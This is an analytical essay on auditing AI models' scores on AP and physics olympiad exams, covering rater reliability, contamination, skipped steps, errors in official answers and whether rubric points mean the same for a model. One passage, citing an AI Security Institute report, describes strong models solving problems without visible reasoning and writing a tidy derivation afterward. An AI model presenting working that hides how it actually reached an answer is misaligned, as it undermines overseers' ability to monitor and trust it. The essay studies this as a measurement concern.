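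Paul and colleagues conclude that the models are strong at algebra and weak at visual and spatial reasoning. They give examples that support this, but don't report how many errors of each kind they found or what share of the visual and non-visual points the models earned. They also don't say in what form each model received the diagrams. An auditor would need to know this to tell whether a model misread a diagram or never received it properly.

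### How one misreading spreads

The clearest example of one error causing others is a 2021 Physics 2 question with a graph of the pressure and volume of a gas. All four models misread the graph's coordinates, so their values for the work done and the change in internal energy were also wrong. For a fixed amount of an ideal gas, temperature is proportional to pressure times volume, so a misread coordinate also leads to a wrong temperature. None of the models found the correct temperatures, and all four then gave the wrong direction for the heat flow between two gas samples in contact.

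The number of points a model loses for such a mistake depends on the guideline. Suppose a question has one point for reading a graph, two for calculations that use the reading and one for a conclusion about heat flow. A model that misreads the graph but does everything else correctly loses one point if the guideline allows carried-forward credit, and all four if it requires correct values throughout.

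Lost points are therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes a model made. Paul and colleagues report yearly totals and examples of errors but not the decision on each rubric point. A model that scored 90% might have misread one graph early on and lost points on several later parts as a result, or it might have made several unrelated mistakes. In the first case, it might be safe to use on problems without graphs, but in the second it might not be.

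OpenAI's 2023 procedure would have hidden misreadings of this kind, because people had already described the pictures. GPT-4's score of 4 in Physics 2 came partly from answers based on those descriptions, so it doesn't show whether the model could have answered the free-response questions from the original exam paper.

### How closely the physicists agreed

Paul and colleagues measured agreement between their raters with the intraclass correlation (ICC). They calculated it separately for each model in each subject, using the ten yearly scores. The ICCs ranged from 0.909 to 0.935 in Physics 1, but from 0.589 to 0.896 in Physics 2.

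The paper labels these as ICCs for the average of three raters. If that is right, a single rater's reliability was lower. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an ICC of 0.935 for the average corresponds to about 0.83 for one rater, and 0.589 corresponds to about 0.32.

But the label is probably wrong, because the published ICCs seem to describe a single rater. Paul and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.849 to 0.985 for the 0.935. They also report Cronbach's alpha, which here is the consistency ICC for the average of three raters. The single-rater interval calculated from that alpha matches the published one. An interval for the average of three would be about 0.944 to 0.995, which doesn't contain 0.935. The other intervals fit the same pattern. If the published ICCs are for one rater, the averages of three would have reliabilities of about 0.98 and 0.81.

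Even a single-rater ICC of 0.589 is low. Paul and colleagues suggest that the Physics 2 answers were harder to score because the questions were more open-ended. A simpler explanation is that some models' scores hardly varied from year to year, which is enough to lower the ICC. The standard deviation (SD) of the yearly scores and Cronbach's alpha (α) are enough to test this. One rater's typical inconsistency, leaving out any constant difference in severity, is:

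inconsistency = SD × √(3 × (1 − α))

| Subject | Model | SD over ten years | ICC | One rater's inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 1 | ChatGPT | 10.5 | 0.912 | 2.9 |
| Physics 1 | Gemini | 10.9 | 0.917 | 3.0 |
| Physics 1 | Claude | 8.9 | 0.909 | 2.4 |
| Physics 1 | DeepSeek | 10.6 | 0.935 | 2.5 |
| Physics 2 | ChatGPT | 10.4 | 0.896 | 3.2 |
| Physics 2 | Gemini | 5.7 | 0.715 | 2.9 |
| Physics 2 | Claude | 6.3 | 0.828 | 1.9 |
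| Physics 2 | DeepSeek | 4.3 | 0.589 | 3.1 |

The SD and the inconsistency are in percentage points. In Physics 2, the raters were about equally consistent on ChatGPT and DeepSeek, even though ChatGPT had the highest ICC and DeepSeek the lowest. DeepSeek's ICC is low mainly because its scores were nearly always high. The physicists therefore agreed quite well on totals, typically to within about 3 percentage points, or a little over one point on a 40-point exam.

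Raters can give close totals and still disagree on single points. If their disagreements were independent from one rubric point to the next, an inconsistency of 3.1 percentage points would mean that two raters disagreed on roughly three of the 40 points. DeepSeek lost an average of 8% of the points in Physics 2, which is also about three out of 40. If this estimate is close, two physicists could have given DeepSeek nearly the same total while having quite different views of where it went wrong.

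Averaging the three raters' scores hides their disagreements in the yearly total. If two raters award a point and the third does not, the total rises by two thirds of a point. An auditor could instead keep all three decisions and recheck any step on which the raters disagreed.

### Was any model better than the others?

Paul and colleagues compared the models using the Friedman test, which checks whether some models rank consistently higher than others across the exam years. In Physics 1, the differences between models were not significant (p = 0.141). Claude had the highest average, but Gemini came first in five of the ten years. In Physics 2, the differences were significant (p = 0.0012).

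In follow-up tests on pairs of models, Claude's average in Physics 2 was significantly lower than Gemini's (by 7.0 percentage points) and DeepSeek's (by 7.9), with a p-value of 0.023 for each comparison. The paper's text reports both differences as significant, but a note under the results table lists only the one between Gemini and Claude. The note gives a significance threshold of 0.0083, which is meant for p-values that haven't been adjusted for the number of comparisons. The p-values in the table are already adjusted, so the usual threshold of 0.05 applies.

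ChatGPT's average was even lower than Claude's, but its scores varied so much from year to year that its differences from Gemini and DeepSeek were not significant. With only ten exam years and a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, a Physics 1 average has a 95% margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models. The study also appears to have only one answer per question from each model, so readers can't tell a model's persistent weaknesses from mistakes it would not have repeated on a second attempt.

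### Other subjects and newer models

No comparable study of another AP subject seems to exist. McGee and Sadler (2024), in *Equity in the Use of ChatGPT for the Classroom*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 on four statistics exams, including the 2011 AP exam. They graded the free-response answers on their own scale from 0 to 4, where 3 meant an acceptable answer that would lose no points and 4 meant one that was also well written and insightful. With a pass mark of 70%, ChatGPT 3.5 failed all four exams and ChatGPT 4 passed them all. A single grade for each answer doesn't show which part was wrong. The results for both versions were also out of date almost immediately, and ChatGPT 3.5 was no longer available when the paper appeared.

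In computer science, AI answers have been scored only informally. *ChatGPT passes the 2022 AP Computer Science A free response section*, a post on a code-sharing site, reports a score of 32 out of 36, with one attempt per question and tables and diagrams left out. In *How Smart is ChatGPT?*, an article in the school newspaper Harker Aquila, a teacher who is also an AP reader assessed a ChatGPT program that used a construct from outside the AP curriculum. The teacher said that readers are supposed to award the points if such code works. This suggests that readers can apply at least some guidelines to an AI's unusual methods without changing the rules.

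Non-exhaustive searches in December 2026 found no later study in which people scored AI answers with official AP guidelines. Paul and colleagues tested models that are now old and were not the strongest available even in late 2025. The error types they reported are a useful checklist, but the scores do not show what current models can do.

A newspaper test gives some idea of the progress since then. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model, correctly answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions on South Korea's college entrance exam in November 2026. The free version of ChatGPT got all 28 English questions right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics, so a study of free versions can still produce very different results from a study of the best models. The test only compared the models' answers with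 the official key, without assessing their working. Claude's perfect score is strong evidence that it can reach the right answers, but it doesn't show whether a physicist or an AP reader would have accepted every step.

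## Do the points mean the same thing when the examinee is an AI?

A reader awards a rubric point when a particular step appears in an answer, but colleges care about the point because of what it implies about the student. A student who integrates C from 0 to 4 and divides by 4 probably understands average values and could find another one later. Few students could write that line without understanding it, so the inference is usually safe. With a language model, the inference can fail even when the reader awards the point correctly.

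How much a point reveals depends on how often examinees earn it with and without the skill in question:

odds of skill after the point = odds before × P(earns point | has skill) / P(earns point | lacks skill)

Suppose students who can do a step write it 90% of the time, and students who can't do it write it 10% of the time. A reader who starts with even odds should be 90% confident that a student who wrote the step can do it. If a model would write the step 60% of the time even without the skill, the same point raises the reader's confidence only from 50% to 60%. A model may write the step without the skill because it was trained on published answers or has a stock of standard phrases. If a model with the skill skips steps or uses unfamiliar methods, it earns the point less often, so a lost point is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill.

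Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a similar argument about exams in general, with AP exams among their examples. People misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Any person who answers the whole set correctly must have the right concept, because no common human misunderstanding would lead to all the correct answers. But a model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person does, answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions wrong.

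An exam score can still predict other exam scores. As Mancoridis and colleagues note, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of AP questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. It is doubtful whether the score also predicts how well the model will do the tasks people actually want it to do.

### Published questions and guidelines

Students practice on the free-response questions, scoring guidelines and sample answers that College Board publishes, but they haven't seen the guideline for the exam they are about to take. A model may have trained on the guideline for the exam it is given, a problem known as contamination. Contamination could have inflated any of the AP Physics scores from late 2025. Still, the four models lost about a quarter of the points on the 2017 Physics 1 exam, so years of publication don't guarantee a high score.

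*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) discusses contamination in unusual detail. The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) is the leading physics competition for school students. Its 2025 theory exam resembled a much harder AP Physics exam, with three long problems worth 10 points each and a marking scheme that gave fractions of a point for small steps. Huang built a system on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and ran it on the exam five times. It scored 30 out of 30 every time under human grading. The paper names no second grader, so Huang may have graded the system alone.

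Students took the exam in July 2025, and Google released the model in February 2026 with a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Huang doesn't find the cutoff reassuring because it usually describes the data for pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Developers can add later material in post-training, when they train the model further on high-quality reasoning problems. The organizers hadn't posted the official solutions on their website by February 2026, but an unofficial site had them.

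Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which seems to run on the same underlying model and so could equally have been trained on the exam, scored only 87.7%, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable because Google used Gemini to grade those answers. The only earlier result that Huang considers both uncontaminated and human-graded is 23.5 out of 30, from a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The improvement since then could come from a better model, a better system around it, leaked solutions or a combination of these.

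Newer results show that models can score highly on questions they could not have seen. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research-level physics problems, on which GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right using literature search and computer code. *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线* (千龙网, 2026), a reprinted promotional article, reports that Huawei's assistant Celia scored 28.6 out of 30 on the new 2026 IPhO theory exam under official marking standards. These are different systems from Huang's, and neither source lists which rubric points the answers earned. The results make it more plausible that a high score on an old exam reflects real ability, but an auditor examining a particular point must still consider that the model may have seen the guideline for it.

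### Standard phrases

Some rubric points are easier to earn from memory than others. On the 2025 calculus question, for example, a student can earn P8, the justification point, either by comparing three calculated values or by stating that the derivative changes sign and that the interval contains no other critical point.

That statement is true here because A′(t) = 38/(25 + t²) − 0.1 ln(t) decreases throughout the interval and can cross zero only once. But a model trained on many calculus solutions could repeat the sentence from its training data without checking it, and the same sentence would be false for a function with two critical points. The three calculated values are harder to produce this way because they are specific to this function.

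Mancoridis and colleagues tested how reliably models that define a concept correctly can also use it correctly. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to apply each one by judging whether an example fitted it, writing an example under given constraints, and editing an example so that it did or did not fit.

The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the writing and editing tasks and misjudged just over a quarter of the examples, compared with the half they would have misjudged by guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

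The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others of that period, so the failure rates are out of date. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can use it. Many teachers have met students who recite a definition perfectly but can't apply it. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a point for a definition or a stock justification as evidence that a model can do the related work. AP exams test both, so an auditor can at least check whether a model that earns the first kind of point also earns the second.

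### Skipped steps

Olympiad marking schemes divide a solution into small steps so that contestants get credit for partial progress. Models often skip some of these steps. Huang told the system to show its work in as much detail as possible, which made skipping much rarer but did not eliminate it. Huang then decided not to deduct points for missing steps that an expert could easily fill in.

Huang admits that this rule is "a bit subjective" but expects that most physics professors would not have deducted points either. The paper doesn't report how many steps were missing or how many points depended on the rule. The solutions are public, so another grader could find out by applying the marking scheme literally. Other evaluations of the same exam avoided the issue by giving full credit for any correct final answer, but that creates a worse problem.

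Huang was also lenient when solutions left out work that the question hadn't asked for. One sub-problem, worth 0.9 points, asked for the speed of an orbiting object at every distance from the center of a mass, under an alternative theory of gravity. The marking scheme gave 0.1 points for working out what happens at very large distances and another 0.1 for very small ones. All five solutions had the correct formula, but some left out one or both of these limits. Huang still gave them full marks because the question only asked for the speed. If Huang had followed the marking scheme literally, those solutions would have lost 0.1 or 0.2 points each, and the scores would not all have been perfect.

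This seems fair for Huang's purpose of finding out whether the system could do the physics. A student who leaves out a step may be hiding a gap in their knowledge, but a model that solves the rest of the problem correctly could usually supply the step if asked. However, someone who has to rely on the written solution must work out the missing step themselves, and an error there could go unnoticed. An auditor should therefore record missing steps separately from wrong ones.

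Three sub-problems required drawings, which the model could not produce. Huang asked for precise written descriptions and gave the points if a student could reconstruct the figure from them without ambiguity. This is a reasonable substitute, but like the spring graphs in the AP Physics study, it tests something different from drawing.

### Unfamiliar methods and approved answers

When the system used a very different method from the official solution, Huang gave full points only if an expert could verify the work without filling in any gaps. It makes sense for this rule to be stricter than the one for skipped steps, because the grader can't use the official solution to guess what a missing line contained.

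Physics competitions normally give credit for alternative methods. In the olympiad exams that *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) covers, human examiners interpreted the rubric case by case, including for answers that followed none of the listed solutions.

AP readers have less freedom. Jeanine Pfeiffer, the former environmental science reader who complained that lists of approved answers exclude valid ones, gave a hypothetical example in Undark. A 2021 question asked for one natural mechanism of soil erosion. A student might answer "wildfire", which scientists have only recently recognized as a major contributor, and lose the point because it wasn't on the list. In Pfeiffer's experience, whether supervisors added such an answer depended on their personalities. She proposed that independent university instructors review disputed answers and that ETS rescore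 earlier papers after every change to the list.

The reply to this complaint is that guidelines already accept alternative answers and that readers help revise them. The biology reader who answered Pfeiffer in the comments said that leaders draft a preliminary rubric and change it after readers give feedback. The same reader also recalled a question leader who ended one dispute with "I am the boss and I said no". Calculus guidelines often list several acceptable arguments, as the one for P8 does. The AP reader who assessed ChatGPT's computer science program said that working code from outside the curriculum should still earn the points.

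The reply is fairly convincing for students in subjects like calculus, but less so for AI models. Senior readers revise the guideline after reading hundreds of that year's answers, all from students. If models tend to use a method that students rarely try, nobody will have considered it. An auditor who applies the published guideline months later also has no chief reader to ask. Losing a point for an unlisted method is therefore weak evidence against a model until an expert has checked whether the method works.

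### Errors in the official materials

Sometimes the official answer is the one that is wrong. Before running the test, Huang asked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to review the IPhO problems and solutions, then checked the errors it reported. Three were real, and Huang could find no public mention of any of them:

- A graph of orbital speeds in a galaxy fell too steeply with distance, which would require negative mass. Contestants had to read a point from the curve and calculate the mass of the galaxy's central bulge. At some points, an accurate reading and the correct formula gave a mass outside the 25% tolerance, so a contestant could lose 0.1 points for correct work.
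- Two figures contradicted each other. One implied that a source of radio waves was moving away from the Sun, and the other showed frequencies shifted as if it were approaching.
- The official solution to another sub-problem contained a wrong formula, although the number that followed was right.

Huang corrected the second figure, widened the acceptable answers for the graph and used the right formula when grading. These corrections were justified, but they relied on the model under test to report errors, so any mistake the model shared with the official solution would have stayed in the exam and earned full marks.

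Faulty materials can distort results much more than this. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), experts reviewed model answers to six physics benchmarks. They found that most of the reviewed answers originally marked wrong reflected grading errors, incorrect reference solutions or ambiguous questions rather than mistakes in the model's physics. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. The corrected scores cover only the questions the experts kept, so removing bad questions may account for part of the rise.

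College Board tests its scoring guidelines on real student answers, so AP materials probably contain fewer errors. But a strong model loses so few points that even a handful of errors could account for much of its apparent failure.

### Working that need not record how the answer was reached

Readers treat a student's working as a rough record of the student's thinking. That assumption is much less safe with a model. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the strongest recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning. A model that can reach an answer this way could also write a textbook derivation afterward and earn every method point.

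Those points would still be a correct judgment of the text. If each step follows from the one before, the derivation proves the answer no matter how the model found it, and someone who needs only that solution can rely on it. But how the model found the answer matters when an auditor uses the derivation to predict what the model will do on the next problem.

The final solutions from Huang's system, for example, were not its first attempts. On one of the three problems, the system wrote four drafts for each sub-problem, merged them in pairs, and then merged the two results. One sub-problem asked for a force that pushes a mass away from the center. Across five runs, five of the 20 drafts gave this force an extra minus sign, so it pulled the mass back. In the next sub-problem, five of 20 drafts added a minus sign while copying the correct force from the previous answer. Huang suspects the model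 had trained on too many problems about springs, where the force does pull back.

The final solutions contained none of these mistakes. Whenever a correct draft was merged with an incorrect one, the result had the correct sign. If that always happens and the drafts fail independently, the system gets the sign wrong only when all four drafts do, with probability 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. Someone who used the model alone would see the error in about a quarter of attempts, though with only 20 drafts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The perfect score therefore describes the whole system, and it would badly mislead anyone planning to use a single draft.

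### What is hard for people may be easy for models

Exam writers know roughly which questions separate strong students from weak ones. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same questions are hard for models. They used Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three versions of Claude 4.5, each with two prompts, for a total of 12 configurations.

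The best configuration answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly. For the 828 questions with complete data, García-Hidalgo and colleagues compared the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of configurations that did. The correlation was only 0.40, where 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for people and models.

Near-perfect scores by themselves lower such a correlation. On 81% of the questions, all 12 configurations were right, which leaves little variation to compare. To allow for this, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that had the same pattern of difficulty as people but were better at every question by the same amount. The simulation gave a correlation of 0.63, well above the real one. There were also 147 questions that every configuration but fewer than half of the candidates got right, compared with about 51 in the simulation.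 The pattern of difficulty therefore seems to differ between models and people, although a simulation with a less uniform advantage might fit the data better.

When the models answered incorrectly, they chose the candidates' most popular wrong option 63.7% of the time. This is close to the 64.9% expected if they had picked wrong options in the same proportions as the candidates, so their mistakes were not obviously strange.

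García-Hidalgo and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not test for contamination. The study's funder operates one of the chatbots they tested, though they left it out of the main comparison. The most important limitation for AP scoring is that all the questions were multiple-choice, so there was no written working to score and no rubric to apply. The results still bear on what an exam score means for a model.

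An auditor should still be wary of using students' results to predict where a model will fail. Only 7% of AB students earned P8, but it requires a standard argument that a model may easily produce. Reading coordinates from a graph is routine for many students, yet all four models in the AP Physics study misread the same one.

### Which points still carry information

The value of a point depends on what it rewards and on whether the model earned or lost it. For the kinds of point discussed above, a reasonable reading would be:

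| Kind of point | Example | If the model earns it | If the model loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine method | P7, considering where A′(t) = 0 | Little information, because almost any solution starts this way | Strong evidence of a problem, unless the model used another valid method |
| Specific result | P9, t = 11.442 with supporting work | Good evidence on a new question, weaker on a published one | Strong evidence of an error, once an expert has checked the official answer |
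| Justification | P8, the argument that the peak is the highest | Good evidence if the argument uses calculated values, weak if it is a stock sentence | Unclear until a reader checks whether the argument is wrong or only incomplete |
| Small intermediate step | A line worth 0.1 points in an olympiad scheme | Little information by itself | Little information, because the model may have skipped it |

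A strong model will earn nearly all the routine points whatever its weaknesses, so an auditor learns mostly from the few points it loses. An expert has to examine each lost point before counting it against the model, because the scoring guideline may be at fault. The points it earns are most informative when the question is new and the answer contains values the model had to work out for that question.

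## How reliable is the credit for a single step?

The decision on a single point can be much less reliable than the total score, because errors on different points can cancel out when the points are added together.

### A reliable total from unreliable points

Suppose a question has nine points, each with a reliability of 0.4. (This figure is only an illustration.) If all nine points reflect the same ability equally well, and the errors on them are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the total:

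9 × 0.4 / (1 + 8 × 0.4) = 3.6 / 4.2 = 0.86

This is a good result for an exam, which uses only the total. The individual decisions look much less reliable. Suppose all the error comes from the readers, and they award each point to half of the answers. Two readers would then make the same decision about a point only 70% of the time. On average, they would disagree about 2.7 of the nine points, even though their totals would have a correlation of 0.86.

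High agreement can hide low reliability, as in the earlier kappa example. At the same reliability, two readers who each award a point to 90% of answers agree on 89% of them, but when one reader denies the point, the other also denies it only 46% of the time. An auditor could raise a single point's reliability to 0.67 by averaging the decisions of three independent readers, but would need nine to make it as reliable as the nine-point total.

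The total is less reliable if the nine points reflect different abilities or if their errors are linked:

| What the points have in common | Reliability of the total |
|---|---|
| Same ability, independent errors | 0.86 |
| Partly related abilities (correlation of 0.5), independent errors | 0.77 |
| Unrelated abilities, independent errors | 0.40 |
| Same ability, but the same error affects three points | 0.78 |
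| Same ability, but the same error affects all nine points | 0.40 |

Real points often reflect different abilities. On the 2025 calculus question, P2 requires a number from a calculator and P8 requires an argument, and someone might be good at only one of these. If r is the correlation between the abilities behind any two points, the reliability of the total is:

0.4(1 + 8r) / (0.4(1 + 8r) + 0.6)

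Errors can also be linked. If three points depend on a value from a graph, a reader who wrongly accepts that value may award all three, so the errors add up instead of canceling out.

A misreading by the model will make the points that depend on it rise and fall together across answers. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how closely the points correlate, will then be too high, and the total will look like a better measure of general ability than it is.

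### Why scorers disagree about a step

Consider a simple problem. A car moving at 20 m/s brakes at a constant 4 m/s². Will it stop before a wall 45 m away? The car needs 5 seconds to stop and would travel 50 m in that time, so it hits the wall. Suppose a model writes:

1. The braking time is 20/4 = 4 s, so the car travels 40 m.
2. Since 40 m is less than 45 m, the car stops before the wall.

Suppose also that the guideline has five points:

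- The correct braking time
- A valid method for finding the distance
- The correct distance
- The correct conclusion about the wall
- Accurate arithmetic

A strict reader could reasonably give this solution no points and a lenient reader four, because they could disagree about each of the following.

Whether a step is judged wrong can depend on where it begins. Line 1 contains a wrong time and a distance that would be right for that time. A reader who treats the line as one step will call it wrong, but one who splits it will find a wrong step and a valid one. Models differ in how they divide their work, so researchers often standardize the steps before anyone looks for errors. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to insert new breaks into solutions to mathematics problems. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers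 removed any whose final answer changed. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) instead told the models to number their steps and perform one logical operation in each.

**Readers may disagree about whether the model made a step it didn't write down.** Line 1 doesn't explain how the model got from 4 s to 40 m. The car's average speed while braking is 10 m/s, and 10 × 4 = 40, so one reader might infer a valid method, while another might deny the method point because the solution doesn't show one.

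Researchers have adopted opposite rules for unsupported claims. Yeadon and colleagues count a plausible claim without support as an error only if it is false. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 1,860 steps in 200 AI solutions to difficult competition mathematics problems, and they marked a step wrong if it lacked enough support. The same step could therefore get different labels in the two datasets.

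The choice of rule matters more as models improve. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) found that models repeatedly lost marks on one electromagnetism question because they didn't state that light is an electromagnetic wave. The researchers attribute this to a peculiarity of the mark scheme, not a misunderstanding of physics. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 98% in electromagnetism in late 2025, so even a few such omissions could account for much of the remaining 2%.

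Readers may disagree about whether a slip is minor, because one may judge it by its cause and another by its consequences. Dividing 20 by 4 and getting 4 is a trivial mistake, but here it leads to the conclusion that the car stops safely. Donaldson and colleagues describe a similar case in which a handwritten solution used 0.16 m instead of 0.15 m for the distance between two plates. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a small numerical error and gave 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave 1, because the wrong distance invalidated both the field and the acceleration that followed from it. Donaldson and colleagues note that other human markers might have used different criteria.

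Grading methods differ on whether a step deserves credit when it follows correctly from an earlier mistake, as Line 2 does from a wrong distance. AP guidelines often allow credit for such a step, but Pandit and colleagues count every step that derives from a mistake as wrong, since a competition proof must be correct throughout to earn full marks. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by asking only for the earliest error. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which examines models' reasoning on puzzles, evaluators use a separate label, "cascading error", for a step that inherits a faulty conclusion. This is probably the most useful option for an auditor, because it records that the step relies on a wrong result without implying that the model made a new mistake.

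The model loses the point for braking time because it divided incorrectly. This error also violates the requirement for accurate arithmetic, but some readers will refuse to deduct a second point for it.

The problem can be much bigger in a real mark scheme. *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education* (Mok, Akhtar et al., 2024) includes a question about the electric field above one end of a charged rod. In one solution, GPT-4 assumed that the horizontal part of the field cancels out, as it would above the middle of the rod. The scheme gives three marks for setting up the horizontal part, two for calculating it and one for the total field, so a literal marker would deduct six of the 14 marks for one wrong assumption.

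Counts of wrong steps have the same weakness. The experts in *Hard2Verify* labeled 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong, but the number of separate mistakes was probably much smaller, because each mistake also made the steps that depended on it wrong.

### How people have scored AI solutions in physics

Mok and colleagues, at University College London, had GPT-4 write three solutions to each of 30 undergraduate physics problems in early 2024. Four graduate students separately marked all 90 solutions. The mark scheme gave only one way to solve each problem, so the graders had to decide for themselves whether to accept other methods, equivalent expressions, units and levels of precision.

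GPT-4 is now only of historical interest, but Mok and colleagues strengthened their study by using four independent graders. If one grader's decisions on a step had a reliability of 0.4, the average of four graders' decisions would have a reliability of 0.73. However, the researchers averaged the total marks for each solution and reported the graders' disagreement as a standard error, which doesn't show which steps the graders disagreed about.

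A larger study relied mostly on one scorer. In *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025) collected 600 solutions to six mechanics problems from the German Physics Olympiad. GPT-4o wrote 480 of them in response to four kinds of prompt, and o1-preview wrote 120. The official scoring schemes gave points for representing the problem, choosing the right physics and applying it, as well as for the final answer. On average, both models outscored the students who competed.

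A physics graduate student scored all 600 solutions, and an experienced teacher independently scored 60 of them, ten for each problem. The average difference between their scores, as a share of the maximum, varied considerably:

| Problem | Average difference between the two scorers |
|---|---|
| Helicopter on Mars | 15.2% |
| Rocket launches and satellites | 12.1% |
| Capsizing iceberg | 6.2% |
| Fall on an exoplanet | 6.0% |
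| Insect hunting | 5.0% |
| Sled pulling | 4.5% |

The helicopter problem was worth ten points, so the scorers typically differed by about one and a half points. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Tschisgale and colleagues rated the insect problem harder than the helicopter problem, but the scorers differed only a third as much on it.

The scorers then discussed their notable differences until they reached a consensus, and the graduate student went back over the other 540 solutions to apply it. Tschisgale and colleagues used the revised scores for their results, but the published differences are from before the revision. They therefore don't show how closely the teacher would have agreed with the final scores.

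Donaldson and colleagues reused the London questions to test newer models. In their first tests, which began in late 2024, each of six models wrote three solutions to every question. The markers scored one in full and only scanned the other two for key steps and results. If they found an error in any of the three, they scored them all in full. This saved time, but the markers could have missed a wrong step in a scanned solution if the key steps and results around it were correct.

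For the smaller tests of late 2025, the markers scored every solution in full and then cross-checked the marks to reach a consensus. The newest models lost so few marks that a few different decisions by the markers could change which model came first. Gemini 3.0 Pro, for example, averaged 99% in classical mechanics, 98% in quantum mechanics and 97% in electromagnetism.

### Why consensus is not independent agreement

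Two scorers who discuss each answer until they agree will always have an agreement rate of 100%. That rate doesn't show how likely they are to be right, which depends on how they reached agreement.

Suppose two readers each make the wrong decision about whether to award a point 20% of the time, independently of each other. They will agree on 68% of answers, and about 6% of those shared decisions will be wrong. If the second reader instead always adopts the first reader's decision, they will agree on every answer, but 20% of their shared decisions will be wrong.

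Discussion can improve scores if one reader points out something the other missed, but the more experienced or confident reader may also win the argument without being right. An auditor needs the readers' separate decisions from before the discussion to know how much they disagreed. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of AI answers about Vietnamese law, reports how well its raters agreed before discussion. Two raters independently labeled the errors in each of 480 answers, with a kappa of 0.72, and a group session led by the main researcher then resolved their differences.

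Scorers' decisions may not be independent if they work from the same materials, even if they never talk to each other. In Sous's physics benchmark study, reviewers examined answers originally marked wrong and decided whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault. Of the 196 questions with two reviewers, 140 (71%) got the same explanation from both. In 34 of the other 56 cases, one reviewer blamed the grader and the other blamed the benchmark, so for 89% of the questions, the reviewers agreed about whether the model was at fault. But their materials included an AI-written preliminary review, which could have led both reviewers to the same mistake.

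### Finding the first wrong step

For an audit, the most relevant evidence comes from datasets in which people read an AI solution and identify the first wrong step. Yeadon and colleagues tested this in a pilot for their study of physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Six annotators independently examined 18 solutions to difficult questions. Averaged over pairs of annotators, they agreed:

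- 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct
- 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error
- 64.3% of the time on the first wrong step, if a difference of one step still counted as agreement
- 43.4% of the time on exactly which step was the first wrong one

These annotators usually agreed that something was wrong, but not on where it first went wrong. The pilot was small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop from 86% to 43% is large. In the discussion afterward, the biggest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and then abandons it. Yeadon and colleagues decided to count a false claim made during such an attempt as an error, but not the failed attempt itself.

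Yeadon and colleagues also needed a rule for solutions with several errors. One of their examples has a wrongly doubled height in step 2 and a separate mistake in step 7 that determines the final answer. Annotators had to choose step 2, the earlier error. Yeadon and colleagues expected that asking annotators to judge which error mattered most would be less reliable. Their rule makes labels more consistent, but someone deciding whether to rely on the model may care more about step 7.

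The pilot also asked annotators to rate each solution's coherence and classify its errors. They gave the same coherence rating in 92% of cases, and three quarters of the error labels fell into two categories. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions from the main study. Locating errors remained difficult there, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 42 of the 237 solutions.

Mathematicians have similar trouble agreeing. For *ProcessBench*, three experts with doctoral-level training first labeled each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more experts until three agreed on a label. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed.

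The first three experts agreed unanimously on 67% of the retained flawed solutions to grade-school problems, but on only 48% of those to the olympiad-level problems in one collection. For solutions without errors, the corresponding figures were 96% and 80%. If the discarded solutions are included, these three experts agreed on only about 46% of the solutions they labeled. Unanimity among three people is a stricter test than agreement between two, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the pairwise rates in the physics pilot.

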